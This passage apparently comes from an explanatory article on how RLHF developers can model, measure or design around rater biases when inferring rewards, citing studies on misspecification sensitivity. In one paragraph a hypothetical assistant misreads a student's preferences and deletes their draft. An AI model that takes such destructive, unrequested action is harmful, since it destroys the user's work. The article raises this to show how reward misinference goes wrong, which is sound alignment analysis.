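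The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without some assumption about how well people plan, the algorithm learned almost nothing useful. Learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption, but the neural network used to learn it was imprecise. For perfectly rational simulated people, the network achieved 87% of the best possible reward, while an exact calculation achieved 98%. The researchers concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, though better networks might reduce the loss.

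In RLHF, the equivalent of a task with known rewards is a comparison with a known correct answer. A developer could learn how raters err on these comparisons and assume they err the same way on others. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues call their version of this assumption very strong, because people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks. For example, a rater's mistakes on arithmetic may be a poor guide to their mistakes on medical advice.

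### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of raters will be exactly right, so it matters whether small mistakes in the model cause small or large errors in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that either can happen. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, an almost perfect model can still give a badly wrong reward. This happens only if people depart from the model at precisely the actions the developer observes, which is unlikely in practice.

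Under a further condition, roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes people less likely to prefer it, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases meet this condition, and in tests on simulated and real human behaviour, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. In the Boltzmann model with a bias term, the error in the inferred lead is likewise proportional to the error in b. If a developer misjudges b by 0.1, the inferred lead is wrong by 0.1/β.

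*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) is less reassuring about tasks with many steps. It proves that many models cannot tolerate even tiny errors in their assumptions about how people discount future rewards or how actions change the world. These are worst-case results, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that the data point to a single reward function. A wrong β matters much less. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds that the Boltzmann model tolerates it, which fits the earlier observation that a single β only rescales the rewards. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no errors of any kind. Developers therefore have more to gain from finding out whether b is zero than from fine-tuning a single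 β.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards from their behaviour. Treating biased people as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess about their rewards. In many cases, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed only noise.

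Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the model accounts for it. In their driving simulation, a driver who planned well merged the same way whether or not they cared about speed. A short-sighted driver who cared about speed began to overtake, which revealed the preference. Noise can help in RLHF for a similar reason. If raters always chose the better answer, their choices would show which answer was better but not by how much. When raters are noisy, a 62% split indicates a smaller difference than an 88% split.

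These encouraging results depend on knowing what kind of bias people have. That is easy in a simulation, where researchers choose the bias, but harder with real people. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues give the example of a student who allows a month for a paper that should take two weeks, then misses the deadline after several late nights. If the student underestimated the work, an AI assistant should encourage an earlier start. But if the assistant's model attributes the delay to a preference for immediate rewards, the assistant might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

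### Assume, measure or redesign

Developers have three main ways to deal with a bias. They can correct for it using an estimate of its size from psychology research, measure it among their own raters, or change the task to reduce its influence.

| Option | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a named bias | A replicated effect size that transfers to rating | Correcting for a bias that raters don't have |
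| Measure it | A cue that the developer can vary at random | Missing biases that nobody thought to test |
| Redesign the task | A format that removes the cause or gives raters better evidence | Introducing a different bias |

Assuming a size for the bias takes the least work, but the assumed size has to be about right. If the true bias is 0.27, subtracting the original studies' 1.09 produces about three times the error of ignoring the bias.

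Measuring the bias avoids this problem. The developer randomly adds a cue to some comparisons, such as a suggested answer, and fits a model with an extra term:

log-odds of choosing A = β(r(A) − r(B)) + bx

Here x is 1 when the cue favours A, −1 when it favours B and 0 when it is absent. Because x is random, the cue is not systematically related to quality, so the developer can estimate b separately from the rewards. The reward model then scores answers without the bx term.

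Such tests need relatively few labels. For an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.27 on closely matched pairs, a developer needs about 1,700 labels, half with the cue and half without, which is about 1% of the number of training comparisons in HH-RLHF. A bias of 1.09 would take only about 110 labels in total. Both figures assume independent labels, so a developer who collects many from the same rater or prompt will need more. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that shared working conditions can also make raters' errors correlated, which reduces the number of independent labels. Its proposed audit sets thresholds for a meaningful effect in advance, which makes it harder to mistake a chance result for a bias.

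Besides repeating items, Ghafouri and colleagues propose varying the wording and randomising the order. Varying the wording can reveal preferences that depend on it, and randomising the order can reveal careless choices. But a rater can pass these checks and still judge the wrong thing. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive". To detect this misunderstanding, developers have to compare how different groups of raters respond to several related items, or ask raters how they understood the question.

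Redesigning the task is the only option that can give raters information they lack. If raters cannot spot a factual error, they may choose between two answers by tone alone. Subtracting the effect of tone then leaves no preference for either answer, so it doesn't show which is correct. A source document or a sound critique might help raters tell. Metz and colleagues argue that developers rely too narrowly on pairwise comparisons, when people can also give feedback through demonstrations, corrections and comments. They also suggest taking into account the situation in which each piece of feedback was given, including what the rater knew and how tired they were. Wu recommends asking raters how confident they are, checking whether their preferences are consistent across several comparisons, and having them state their criteria before they choose, but did not test these changes.

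A new rating format can introduce new errors. Side-by-side comparison may protect raters from the less-is-better effect but lead them to exaggerate small differences in quantity. Developers can test for new errors by randomly assigning raters to the old and new formats and comparing their accuracy on items with known answers.

These options can be combined. A developer might fix the most obvious problems in the task, then use replicated effect sizes as a first estimate of any remaining bias. Suppose this estimate is 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.3 because the effect may not transfer to rating. If a randomised test then gives an estimate of zero, with a standard error of 0.1, weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a combined estimate of 0.03. The published effect size would get much more weight if the developer had tested only a few dozen labels.
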